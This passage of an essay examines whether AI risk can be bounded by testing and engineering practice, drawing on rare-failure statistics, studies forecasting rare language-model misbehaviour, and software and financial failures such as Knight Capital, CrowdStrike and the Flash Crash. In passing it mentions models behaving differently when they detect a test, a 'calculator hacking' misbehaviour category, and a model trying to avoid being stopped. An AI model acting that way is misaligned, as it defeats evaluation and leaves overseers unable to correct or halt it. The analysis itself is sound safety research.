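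The gap arises because an agent that loses its progress after a failure needs four successes in a row, while one that keeps its progress can fail between successes. If each attempt succeeds with a small probability p, the chance of finishing within B attempts is roughly Bp^4 in the first case and (Bp)^4/24 in the second. Ten times as many attempts therefore raise the risk about tenfold in the first case and about ten-thousandfold in the second. A developer who gives an agent somewhere to save its work could make an old safety test almost irrelevant. Both figures also assume that the agent is never more likely to succeed at a step in real use than it was in the test, which the test can't check.

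### High volume and exact copies

Unlike aircraft engineers, AI developers can run identical copies of a model on thousands of machines at once, so a test of one copy is evidence about all of them. By Butler and Finelli's arithmetic, ten million copies would complete 10^10 hours of testing in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. On this view, the million-year estimate reflected how expensive hardware was in 1993, and AI could become the best-tested technology in history.

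This reply is right that copying a model makes tests cheap, but copying also multiplies use. If a developer tests a model on as many runs as customers will make in a year, a clean result rules out more than about three failures in that year, but not fewer, however many runs there are. To show that a catastrophe is unlikely, the developer has to test the model far more than customers use it, and companies are selling large-scale use. Running more copies in the same simulated setting also doesn't correct a mistake in the setting or in the judge.

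Skilled testers can get more out of each attempt by searching for failures instead of waiting for them. Kaur describes a hypothetical testing campaign that would find a dangerous behaviour in 90% of unsafe models and produce a false alarm for 10% of safe ones. If the campaign finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. For a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs, the same reduction would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts. Targeted searching therefore handles rare failures much better than sheer volume. However, the 90% is invented, and to measure the real rate testers need a model that they already know is dangerous. The measured rate will be too high for a new model if that model behaves differently when it detects a test.

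### Forecasting rare behaviour from smaller samples

Researchers have also looked for ways to estimate failure rates without waiting for failures. They can measure the probability that a model will give a harmful reply to a request, even when that probability is very small. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the AI company Anthropic, measured this probability for a sample of requests and used the highest values to predict how high it would be for the worst request in a much larger set.

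The researchers used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used for record floods and similar events. The most dangerous requests in a sample fall roughly on a straight line when plotted against their rarity on a suitable scale. The researchers fitted a line to the ten highest values and extended it. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases involving dangerous chemical or biological information. Across all the sample sizes they tried for this kind of misuse, the figure was 72%, and about a third of the forecasts were too low.

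Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for up to about a thousand times as many requests as they had sampled. They expect the method to extend to billions of requests, which would require extending the forecast line only somewhat further. Butler and Finelli would have objected that a reliability model that works at moderate failure rates may not work at extremely low ones, and that nobody can run the experiment to find out. The method also assumes that later requests come from the same distribution as the sample and that attackers don't adapt to the AI's answers, but real attackers do.

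Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the individual probabilities, generally with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting needs. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, collected answers from this unsafe version, and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The average of these weights over all the answers estimates the original model's harm rate. With 500 samples, they could estimate rates of around one in 10,000. They checked the method against direct counts of 10,000 answers per request, but this could not check its much lower estimates, including the 5 in a trillion for Phi-4. The method requires a judge that recognises harm reliably and access to the model's internal workings, which outside testers often lack.

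The forecasts closest to real use come from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They compared the rate of misbehaviour in these replies with the rate after release. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Where the real rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time, and most of its forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate.

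The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were nevertheless no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They did beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where rates had changed noticeably. The largest error was on calculator hacking, which the method predicted at 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the live system, and calculated that with a perfect simulation the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Littlewood and Strigini described this doubt about test settings in 2011. Here, the differences between the simulation and the live system caused a much larger error than the change in users' conversations did.

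A 21-fold error is tolerable for a nuisance that developers can measure again after release, but Williams and colleagues say their method doesn't extend to catastrophes. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards. That would help with failures that old conversations can provoke, but not with failures involving tools or actions that only the new model has, because the old conversations might never give it a reason to try them.

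## Financial losses caused by software faults

Ordinary practices reduce losses only if people use them. In each of the four failures described here, somebody skipped a well-known practice. In three of them, the company already used that practice or had planned to.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, it lost over $460 million after an engineer made a mistake while installing new software. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading, investigated. Its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the failure's origins back nine years. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

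Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the exchanges. SMARS had an old function, Power Peg, which counted the shares traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 engineers moved the counting step to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would keep sending orders without limit if anything switched it on, but nothing did for seven years.

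In July 2012 Knight's engineers wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to open on 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a setting attached to an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. The engineers installed it on a few servers at a time from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight. When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly and the eighth started Power Peg. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight was left unintentionally holding about $3.5 billion of shares and owing about $3.15 billion of others.

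No second person checked the installation. The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" could have averted the event. Other groups at Knight had written procedures for installing code, but the SMARS team did not. Knight also had no automatic cut-off. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the system that sent the orders. Instead, it relied on staff to watch a screen that didn't show the limits.

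From about 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Senior staff noticed the growing positions as soon as trading began but couldn't identify their source. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, but the earlier version was unsafe, and the rollback activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

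Knight bore almost all of the loss, but its trades also moved share prices, giving some other traders worse prices than they should have got and others better ones. Knight could easily correct the installation error but could not recover the trading loss. Eleven months later, its parent company combined with another trading firm. Knight also paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under its market access rule. The rule required brokers to have controls against erroneous orders, and had applied to Knight for a year before the loss.

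### TSB, April 2018

TSB, a British retail bank, had about 5.2 million customers in 2018. It separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept running on Lloyds' computer systems. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015, partly because it expected financial returns from moving TSB onto Sabadell's technology. Sabadell's subsidiary SABIS built a new version of its platform for Britain, and TSB moved most of its operations and customer data to it over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018.

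The data arrived safely, with every account transferred "to the penny" according to TSB (2019), but many customers couldn't reach their money. On the Monday, only about 10% of attempts to log in to internet banking succeeded, and 59% of payments attempted there failed, according to the *Final Notice* (2022) to the bank from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat customers. People who couldn't log in phoned instead, but another configuration error left only about a quarter of the planned telephone capacity working. Callers who reached the automated system waited about 90 minutes, and 70% of them gave up. Others went to branches, where the software was also crashing.

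One major cause was that SABIS had configured TSB's two new data centres differently in some respects, although they were supposed to be identical. TSB had planned to test its digital services with both centres running at once, but cut back this test around the end of February 2018. The FCA found that the full test would probably have revealed the problem. The people who made the decision considered only the risk that testing would disrupt services already live on the new platform. They treated the question as purely technical and did not take it to the committee that should have decided it. The Scottish Financial Review's *TSB and parent Sabadell mauled by IT crash report* (2019) quotes a former board member as saying the decision "was kept from me and the rest of the TSB board".

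TSB's migration took place under documented time pressure. In September 2017, TSB decided that it was too far behind and needed a new plan. Nine days later, before finishing that plan, it publicly announced that it would migrate in the first quarter of 2018. Types of testing that should have run in sequence then ran in parallel, and testing ended only the day before the decision to go ahead. SABIS and its most important suppliers provided letters about their readiness, but the FCA describes these as partly statements of good intention, and all but one listed unfinished tasks or tests.

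TSB disputes part of this account. Slaughter and May, the law firm TSB commissioned to investigate, criticised the testing and the board. TSB replied that the board had relied on nine successful dress rehearsals, a pilot with more than 1,600 employees and assurances from suppliers. It had also moved some services earlier, such as cash machines and card payments. These preparations were substantial, but the services that moved early were technically simpler, and none of the preparations revealed the difference between the data centres. Computer Weekly reported that IBM described taking a more cautious approach with another institution. Engineers ran several trial migrations, reversed each one and fixed what had gone wrong, then opened the new platform to staff and selected groups of customers before everyone else.

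TSB detected the trouble almost immediately. The mobile app went live at 6:45 p.m. on the Sunday, and by 7 p.m. the bank had shut down digital banking because about 40 customers had reported seeing other people's finances. Repairs took much longer because TSB could not return to Lloyds' systems. The bank did not get back to normal until 10 December, nearly eight months later.

TSB's IT failure left up to 1.9 million customers unable to bank online, some for several weeks, according to the BBC's *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report*. Customers lost hours trying to reach the bank, but TSB bore most of the financial loss. It paid £32.7 million in redress within the first year, and the total cost reached £330 million, including losses to fraudsters who exploited the confusion (Lunn, 2019, *TSB board "lacked common sense" before IT meltdown*). The two regulators later fined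 TSB a combined £48.65 million, the Bank of England announced.

### The CrowdStrike update, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that businesses install on their computers to detect attacks. The program, called a sensor, runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a serious error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike occasionally releases new code for the sensor, and frequently sends out small files that specify which suspicious behaviour the existing code should look for.

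In February 2024 CrowdStrike released a sensor with a new kind of detection rule. The rule's definition had 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The mismatch did no harm at first, because every early rule had a wildcard in the 21st field, which matched anything, so the sensor didn't need a value to compare. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out a rule with a real condition in that field. Sensors tried to read the missing 21st value, read outside the memory they were supposed to use, and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes this sequence.

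Several tests had missed the mismatch. All 12 automated test cases used a wildcard in the 21st field. A separate program that checked new rules was written on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values, so it approved the faulty one. CrowdStrike had already released four rules of this kind without trouble, and its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) lists those successes among the reasons it went ahead. Four successes are very weak evidence, especially since none of those rules had used the 21st field. Even if the releases had been independent and similar to the fifth, they would have been consistent with a failure rate of up to 53% per release, at 95% confidence (because 0.47^4 ≈ 0.05).

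Staged release was the missing practice that mattered most. CrowdStrike already used it for new sensor code, which went first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else. Customers could also stay one or two versions behind. But the company classed the detection files as configuration data and sent them out without those stages. According to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), the update affected about 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of those devices and waited, it might have crashed about 85,000.

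CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it, but many that had were already down. About 99% of Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update. Rust, the memory-safe language that helped Google, might not have prevented the crash. It would have caught the attempt to read a missing value, but a Rust program usually stops when that happens, and stopping a program in the kernel can also crash the machine.

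CrowdStrike's customers bore most of the direct losses from its outage. Parametrix (2024), an insurance company, estimated that America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion, including $1.15 billion in banking. It expected insurance to cover at most 10% to 20% of the total. The estimate is rough because Parametrix published it only five days after the outage, and the company also sells insurance against such events. About three-quarters of the largest banks were affected, according to Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024), because so many relied on the same supplier.

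British financial firms seem to have been harmed less. The FCA's *CrowdStrike outage* reports "minimal consumer harm" and says firms that had already identified what each important service depended on could restore those services first. This is some evidence that preparation works, although it comes from the regulator that requires that preparation.

### Horizon, from 1999

Fujitsu supplied the Horizon accounting system to the Post Office, a state-owned British company whose branches are mostly run by self-employed subpostmasters. Errors in Horizon made it look as if money was missing from branches. Hundreds of subpostmasters were wrongly convicted between 1999 and 2015, and many more used their savings to cover losses that had never happened, according to LBC's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*.

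In the earlier failures, a fault led directly to a crash or many bad trades, whereas Horizon's errors did little harm until somebody acted on them. Reconciliation showed when a branch's recorded takings didn't match its cash, but instead of investigating both records, the Post Office trusted the computer's and demanded the difference from the subpostmaster. Its chair, Nigel Railton, later admitted that the Post Office "did not listen to postmasters".

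Subpostmasters noticed the shortfalls at once, but the Post Office took more than 15 years to stop blaming them. Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009. In 2015 the Post Office dismissed the independent investigators it had hired, and it later spent more than £100 million of public money fighting subpostmasters in court, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*.

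The subpostmasters bore the loss first, and taxpayers have since paid much of the compensation. By 30 September 2026, about £1,731 million had gone to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. When LBC published its report, Fujitsu had still not said how much it would contribute or when. The government has ordered an independent investigation into the software that branches used before Horizon.

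Money cannot make up for much of the harm. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) describes people who were held liable for small sums and others who went to prison. The Post Office Project's *Inquiry Report 1* (2025) quotes a passage from the inquiry's report, according to which a significant share of the postmasters who have died since the inquiry began had not received all the money they were owed. The original fault was informational, a wrong number in a ledger, but it led to losses of liberty because an institution with the power to prosecute relied on that number.

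### Whether the failures count against the practices

A defender of ordinary engineering can accept everything in these accounts. Knight needed a second technician to spend a few minutes reviewing its deployment. CrowdStrike added a check for mismatched fields on the day of the outage, and six days later it added another to stop sensors from reading a missing value. If such simple measures would have prevented losses of hundreds of millions of dollars, the cases are evidence that ordinary engineering practices work, and AI developers have good reason to copy them.

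This defence looks stronger in hindsight than it is. An investigator who starts from an accident can nearly always find a check that would have stopped it. These companies had carried out many checks: Knight installed its code in stages, TSB held nine rehearsals, and CrowdStrike ran a stress test. Before the accidents, nobody knew which of the many possible further checks would matter. Still, the companies didn't need hindsight to think of the practices they left out. Knight had written procedures in other teams, TSB had planned the test it cut, and CrowdStrike released its code in stages.

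The other reading starts from that same fact. These were well-funded companies, most of them under close regulation, and they knew what to do but didn't always do it. That barely affects the case for copying their methods, but in a forecast it may matter more than how good the methods are. Suppose a practice prevents 99% of a certain kind of failure when engineers follow it, and they follow it 90% of the time. Then:

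Share of failures prevented = 0.99 × 0.90 ≈ 89%

Making the practice perfect would raise this only to 90%, while getting engineers to follow it 99% of the time would raise it to 98%. Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that people skip the practice at random. TSB cut its testing because the project was late, and it was late partly because it was difficult, so TSB skipped the test when a fault was most likely.

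Of the four cases, pressure of time and cost best explains TSB's. Knight was working towards a launch date set by the stock exchange, but the SEC blames missing procedures and doesn't say that anyone was in a hurry. CrowdStrike had a good reason to move fast, since any delay in sending out a detection rule gives attackers more time. Pressure of time and cost doesn't explain Horizon at all. The Post Office could spend £100 million on a court case, so it could have afforded to investigate its software, but it seems not to have wanted to find itself at fault.

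The cases also weaken the idea that companies will take care if they have to pay for their own failures. Knight stood to lose more than anyone from a runaway trading program, yet it had no automatic limit. TSB also paid for most of its failure. Financial incentives probably help, and four cases can't show otherwise, but the incentives weren't enough to prevent these failures.

An earlier, smaller loss did not prepare Knight for the larger one. In October 2011 one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight limited that system to market hours, made it stop quoting prices after a trade, and added an item to a checklist. It did not ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. The SEC criticised it for reacting "narrowly", with changes that would stop only "the exact problem at hand from recurring". The repair cycle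 itself has a weakness, because a company can complete it and still be exposed to a much larger failure. Knight's larger loss came ten months after the first and was sixty times the size. Anyone who expects small AI incidents to prevent large ones has to assume that developers will draw broader lessons than Knight did.

This evidence doesn't show how often companies neglect known practices. The four cases are famous because they went wrong, and nobody writes an official report about the thousands of software changes a bank makes safely. The British outage figures suggest that the problem extends beyond famous cases, since planned changes were among the most common causes, but they don't include the number of changes that went well. The true rate of neglect could be low. If a company skips an important check in one change out of a hundred, its customers may rarely notice, but that rate would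 be far too high for changes that could cause a catastrophe. Steven Byrnes can therefore doubt that AI companies have the culture and time for rigorous engineering without assuming that they are unusually careless.

The dispute is less sharp if we judge a practice together with the people who follow it. A check that depends on a busy technician's memory is worse than one that runs automatically, and good engineers design for forgetful colleagues. CrowdStrike now has a tool that checks the number of fields whenever engineers build a new sensor. Knight could have connected its $2 million limit to the system that sent the orders, so that it wouldn't have mattered that nobody was reading the e-mails. On this view, some of the blame that seems to belong to negligent staff belongs to practices that were too easy to skip, and engineers can improve those practices.

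That remedy has limits, because someone still has to decide which checks are compulsory and may be able to waive them. TSB's managers could narrow a planned test without telling the board. The Post Office's accounts repeatedly showed a discrepancy, but a more reliable warning would have achieved little while the people receiving it were sure the computer was right.

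## Financial losses when the software worked as designed

Investigators traced the Knight Capital failure to a server that a technician had missed, and the CrowdStrike failure to a value that the code failed to supply. Financial firms have also lost heavily when their software worked as specified. In some cases the designers had a wrong model of the market, and in others several correct programs reacted badly to one another. Ordinary testing rarely reveals either problem because it checks a program against its specification.

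### Value-at-risk

Banks and investment funds use value-at-risk (VaR) to express how much they could lose as a single number. A portfolio's 99% one-day VaR is the loss it should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. Suppose a fund holds £100 million of shares, and the standard deviation of its daily returns, which measures how far they typically stray from the average, is 1%. If returns follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) around an average close to zero, one day in a hundred brings a loss of more than 2.33 standard deviations. Therefore:

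99% one-day VaR = 2.33 × 1% × £100 million = £2.33 million

The fund should lose more than £2.33 million on two or three of the 250 trading days in a year. VaR doesn't indicate how much more, so a portfolio with a low VaR can still have a ruinous worst case.

A trader might receive £10,000 a day for promising to pay £5 million if an event with a 0.5% daily chance happens. The trader makes money on 99.5% of days, so the 99% VaR shows no loss. But the expected payout is £25,000 a day (0.5% of £5 million), so the trader loses £15,000 a day on average.

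Now suppose the trader makes ten such promises. If the ten events are independent, the chance that at least one happens on a given day is about 5%, and the VaR rises to £4.9 million (one payout minus the day's fees). If all ten promises depend on the same event, the chance of paying anything stays at 0.5%. The VaR again shows no loss, although the trader could now owe £50 million in one day. By this measure the concentrated position looks safer than the diversified one, so a bank that limits its traders only by VaR gives them a reason to concentrate their risk.

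### Mortgage securities in 2008

Models of mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis also underestimated how many losses could occur at the same time. A bank creates these securities by pooling home loans and selling claims on the borrowers' payments. Investors with junior claims absorb the first losses, and those with senior claims lose money only if many borrowers default.

In a hypothetical pool of 100 loans, each loan has a 5% chance of default, and senior investors lose money only if more than 20 loans default. If defaults are independent, the chance of that is about one in 50 million. But suppose there is a one in ten chance that house prices fall across the country, and each loan's chance of default is 27.5% if they fall and 2.5% if they don't. Each loan still has a 5% chance of default overall, so an analyst who checked the loans one by one would find nothing wrong, but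 senior investors now have about a 9% chance of losing money.

The real models did allow for some correlation, but much less than appeared when American house prices fell. Borrowing by the banks and funds that owned the securities added a second shared risk. *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2008) cites a calculation by the economist Markus Brunnermeier that the expected mortgage losses were no larger than the wealth lost when American share prices drop by 2% or 3%. Share prices fall that much fairly often without causing a crisis. The mortgage losses did more damage because investors who had borrowed to buy the securities had to sell assets. Their sales lowered prices, and lenders responded by demanding more collateral, which forced further sales.

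### Losses of 25 standard deviations

Even for a single portfolio, VaR depends on the shape of the distribution the model assumes. In August 2007, a large fund run by the investment bank Goldman Sachs lost much of its value. Goldman's chief financial officer, David Viniar, said the bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2008) calculates how rare such days would be if losses followed a normal distribution (a "sigma" is one standard deviation).

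The middle column of this table gives their results. For comparison, the last column uses a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large losses are much more common. In this distribution, a loss twice as large is one-eighth as likely, and the distribution matches the normal one at three standard deviations.

| Daily loss of at least | Normal distribution: once in | Heavy-tailed example: once in |
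|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 3 years | 3 years |
| 5 standard deviations | 13,932 years | 14 years |
| 10 standard deviations | 5 × 10^20 years | 110 years |
| 25 standard deviations | 1.3 × 10^135 years | 1,700 years |

A risk manager with three years of data could hardly tell the two distributions apart, because they differ mainly in losses that the data don't contain.

Heavy-tailed losses could explain one day with a loss of 25 standard deviations, but not several in a row if the days are independent. Dowd and colleagues accepted that real losses are heavy-tailed but considered this irrelevant, because moving the decimal point by a hundred places would still leave the event practically impossible. In the heavy-tailed example, however, it moves by more than 130 places, and such a loss might happen once or twice in recorded history. The chance that a second follows immediately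 is still only about one in 430,000, so either something linked one day's loss to the next or the standard deviation used was far too low.

Nassim Taleb's book *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) discusses an earlier case, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which collapsed in 1998. At least two of its partners described the loss as a 10-sigma event and therefore not their fault. Taleb answers that if you don't trust a ruler, measuring a table with it tells you about the ruler. Bayes' rule shows how strong this objection is. Suppose someone begins with odds of a million to one in favour of the normal distribution over the heavy-tailed one in the table. A single daily loss of 10 standard deviations has a probability of about 7.6 × 10^-24 under the first and 3.6 × 10^-5 under the second:

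Posterior odds of normal = 10^6 × (7.6 × 10^-24) / (3.6 × 10^-5) ≈ 2 × 10^-13

After one day's loss, the odds are about five trillion to one against the model, which had seemed almost certainly right. The program that calculated the standard deviation may still have had no faults.

### The quantitative funds in August 2007

The Goldman fund was one of many that used computer models to choose shares. These funds bought shares that their models rated attractive and sold short (borrowed and sold) those rated unattractive, so that gains and losses from a rise or fall in the whole market would roughly cancel out. In the second week of August 2007, some of the most successful funds reported record losses while the broader market was fairly calm. In their first paper on the episode, Khandani and Lo cited press reports of losses between 5% and 30% for the month.

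Khandani and Lo think the losses began when one or more large funds had to sell quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losing money on something unrelated to shares. Other funds used similar models and so held similar positions. The first funds' sales pushed down the prices of shares the others owned, and their purchases to close short positions pushed up the prices of shares the others had bet against. The other funds lost money on both and had to reduce their own positions, which moved prices further.

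Borrowing made this much worse. A fund with £100 million of its own money and £800 million of positions loses £24 million if the positions fall by 3%. If it then halves its positions to satisfy its lenders, a full recovery in prices earns back only about £12 million. Prices recovered on Friday 10 August, when Khandani and Lo's simulated portfolios regained nearly everything they had lost since Monday. A fund that had cut its positions earlier in the week would have missed part of the recovery. The quick reversal suggests that forced trading, rather than bad news about the companies, had moved the prices.

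Funds keep their holdings secret, so the evidence for this explanation is indirect. Khandani and Lo ranked about 1,500 American shares by five well-known measures, such as the company's book value relative to its share price. If funds that relied on such measures were all selling, shares at the top and bottom of the rankings should have changed hands unusually often. The rankings never explained more than 5% of the variation in trading between shares before July, but they explained over 10% in early August. Khandani and Lo call their conclusions speculative. They first assumed that some people in the industry knew exactly what had happened, but later doubted that even the traders involved understood the wider situation.

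A fund's risk model can be accurate when few people use the strategy and become wrong as more adopt it. The model estimates risk from past prices, which date from a time when fewer competitors would sell the same shares on the same day. Rothman, an industry analyst, concluded soon afterwards that the risk models had understated the danger because their makers had not allowed for quantitative funds spreading losses to one another. More careful programming within a single fund would not have corrected this, because the models lacked data on what other funds owned.

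### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, trading programs reacted to one another within seconds. That afternoon, many of the almost 8,000 American shares and exchange-traded funds fell by 5% to 15% and then recovered most of the loss, according to a joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). A few shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000.

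The fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt, and standing offers to buy the E-mini had shrunk by more than half since the morning. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its shareholdings against a fall. The company set its program to sell at a target rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale went, according to the regulators' summary in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

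This rule uses volume as a sign of how much the market can absorb. That is usually reasonable, but volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts among themselves. If 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 1,800 in the next. If other traders then pass those contracts back and forth and volume rises to 60,000, the program sells 5,400, even though there are no new buyers who want to keep them. The same company had made a similar sale within the previous year, partly by hand and partly with programs whose rules also included price and time. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours that time, compared with 20 minutes on 6 May.

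High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold much for long, were probably among the first buyers. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts and then, between 2:41 and 2:44, sold about 2,000 of them. The resulting volume made the selling program sell faster, and the price dropped about 3% in those four minutes. High-frequency traders then began passing contracts rapidly back and forth, trading over 27,000 in 14 seconds but buying only about 200 more than they sold. Offers to buy fell below 1% of their level that morning.

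At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The safeguard activates when a chain of waiting orders would push the price outside a set range. During the halt, traders could submit, change or cancel orders, and the exchange then restarted trading with the kind of auction it uses to open each day. Enough buyers appeared for the price to stabilise and then rise. The selling program kept running until about 2:51, well into the recovery, so its rule did little visible harm once buyers had returned.

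Individual shares fared worse after the halt. Many trading firms had built pauses into their programs, and the sudden fall triggered many of them at once. Staff worried that their data were wrong or that they had missed news of a disaster, and a significant number of firms withdrew from the market. Each firm had good reason to stop, but together they removed the buyers while other people's sell orders remained. Some of those orders were matched with one-penny bids that market makers had posted only to satisfy a duty to quote a price. The exchange's halt had avoided this problem because it stopped buyers and sellers at the same time.

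After the close, the exchanges and the industry's own regulator agreed to cancel all trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. They cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in 286 securities according to SEC testimony that month. Anyone who had sold at half the 2:40 price had to accept the loss, because the price had not moved far enough for the trade to be cancelled.

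### Two accounts of the cause

FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the regulators regarded the large sale as the main trigger. They also said high-frequency traders contributed to the decline, first by selling aggressively and then by creating misleading volume. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". The seller, widely reported to be Waddell & Reed, said it had not intentionally disrupted the market.

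Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, used records of every E-mini trade that day and on the three days before. They defined high-frequency traders as the 16 most active accounts that traded all day without building up large holdings, and compared second-by-second changes in their holdings with changes in price. This relationship did not change significantly while prices were falling, but it did for slower traders who played a similar role. The high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, far fewer than the 75,000 in the sale. According to this explanation, the crash happened because the sale exceeded what the usual intermediaries were willing to hold, and the fastest of them traded much as they always did.

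The two accounts are not fully independent, because the regulators drew on an early version of this research. In 2011 Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse, and in 2014 they still described the traders as contributing to it. In the final version, they focused on whether the traders' behaviour changed and avoided drawing causal conclusions from the link between holdings and prices.

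Both accounts could be right, since trading behavior that does no harm on an ordinary day can be destructive when buyers are scarce, but they lead to different repairs. The fast traders could have looked for faults if their programs had behaved abnormally, but if the programs were working normally, there was less to fix. Adding a price limit to the selling company's program would probably have helped, but it would not have made the go-betweens willing to hold more the next time someone needed to sell in a hurry.

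### What carries over to AI

The selling program targeted trading volume, which was measurable, but its owner presumably wanted to sell at a reasonable price. Volume stopped being a good substitute for that aim partly because of the program's own sales. Developers who train an AI system towards a measurable substitute for their real aim run the same risk, and a more capable system can change its surroundings more than a selling program can. The risk from interacting models also applies to AI. A developer might test one copy of a model ten million times without seeing what happens when thousands of copies respond to the same event. Those copies would be identical, while the competing funds' models were only similar.

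AI companies could also move risk into the tail, as the trader with ten promises did. Suppose a developer reduces an AI agent's serious errors from one in 1,000 decisions to one in 10,000, and customers respond by letting it make decisions with a hundred times as much at stake. The expected loss will be ten times higher. This can happen without any dishonesty if people decide how much to trust the system by counting its small failures.

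The financial system's means of recovery are harder to apply to AI. Kirilenko and colleagues note that all E-mini trading takes place on one exchange, so a single computer could stop every trader, and none of the trading programs could get around the halt. Shares trade on many exchanges, and the market-wide halts that existed in 2010 did not activate that day. An AI model that runs only on its developer's servers is more like the E-mini, because the developer can switch it off. If outsiders have copied the model, nobody can stop every copy from one place. A model that tries to avoid being stopped would pose a further problem, which the exchange did not face.

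Exchanges could cancel trades because a trade is an entry in a record, and the parties were still there to accept the correction. A bad payment made by an AI system might be reversible in the same way, but the harm from an AI system helping somebody release a pathogen would not be.

In 2008, governments lent to failing banks, guaranteed their debts and bought shares in them. This was possible because governments could still tax, borrow and create money when a bank failed, and because hospitals, courts and power stations kept working. The rescue did not prevent a severe recession, but it gave people time to change the rules and repair the models. Governments could probably do the same after an AI failure that bankrupted a few companies, but they could not after one that killed most of the people who would organise the rescue or left an AI system in control of the institutions they would need.

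## Whether the right behaviour can be specified and measured

Engineers can repair wrong behaviour only if they know what the right behaviour is. The selling program in the Flash Crash followed its owner's rule exactly, so nobody could have found the problem by comparing the program with the rule. Aircraft engineers have dealt with this difficulty for decades, and their experience suggests that deciding what a system should do is harder than making it do that.

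### Requirements in aircraft software

Bloomfield and Rushby summarise the development of critical systems, such as flight controls, in eight steps:

1. Engineers describe the environment, including the aircraft, the weather, the sensors and how often each sensor fails.
2. They write system requirements, which state the effects the system should have, such as keeping the aircraft's altitude within a certain range.
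3. In a hazard analysis, they look for circumstances in which a system with those requirements could cause harm, such as by pitching the nose down when no pilot has asked for it.
4. They write safety requirements, which limit what the system may do and how often it may fail. In a civil aircraft, for example, no single fault may cause a catastrophe.
5. They validate the requirements by checking that these deal with every hazard. A remedy can bring hazards of its own, as a fire-suppression system does, so engineers repeat the analysis until it settles.
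6. They write a system specification, which describes how the system will work.
7. They verify that the specification and the finished system meet the safety requirements.
8. They set out an argument, with evidence, that all of this justifies putting the system into service.

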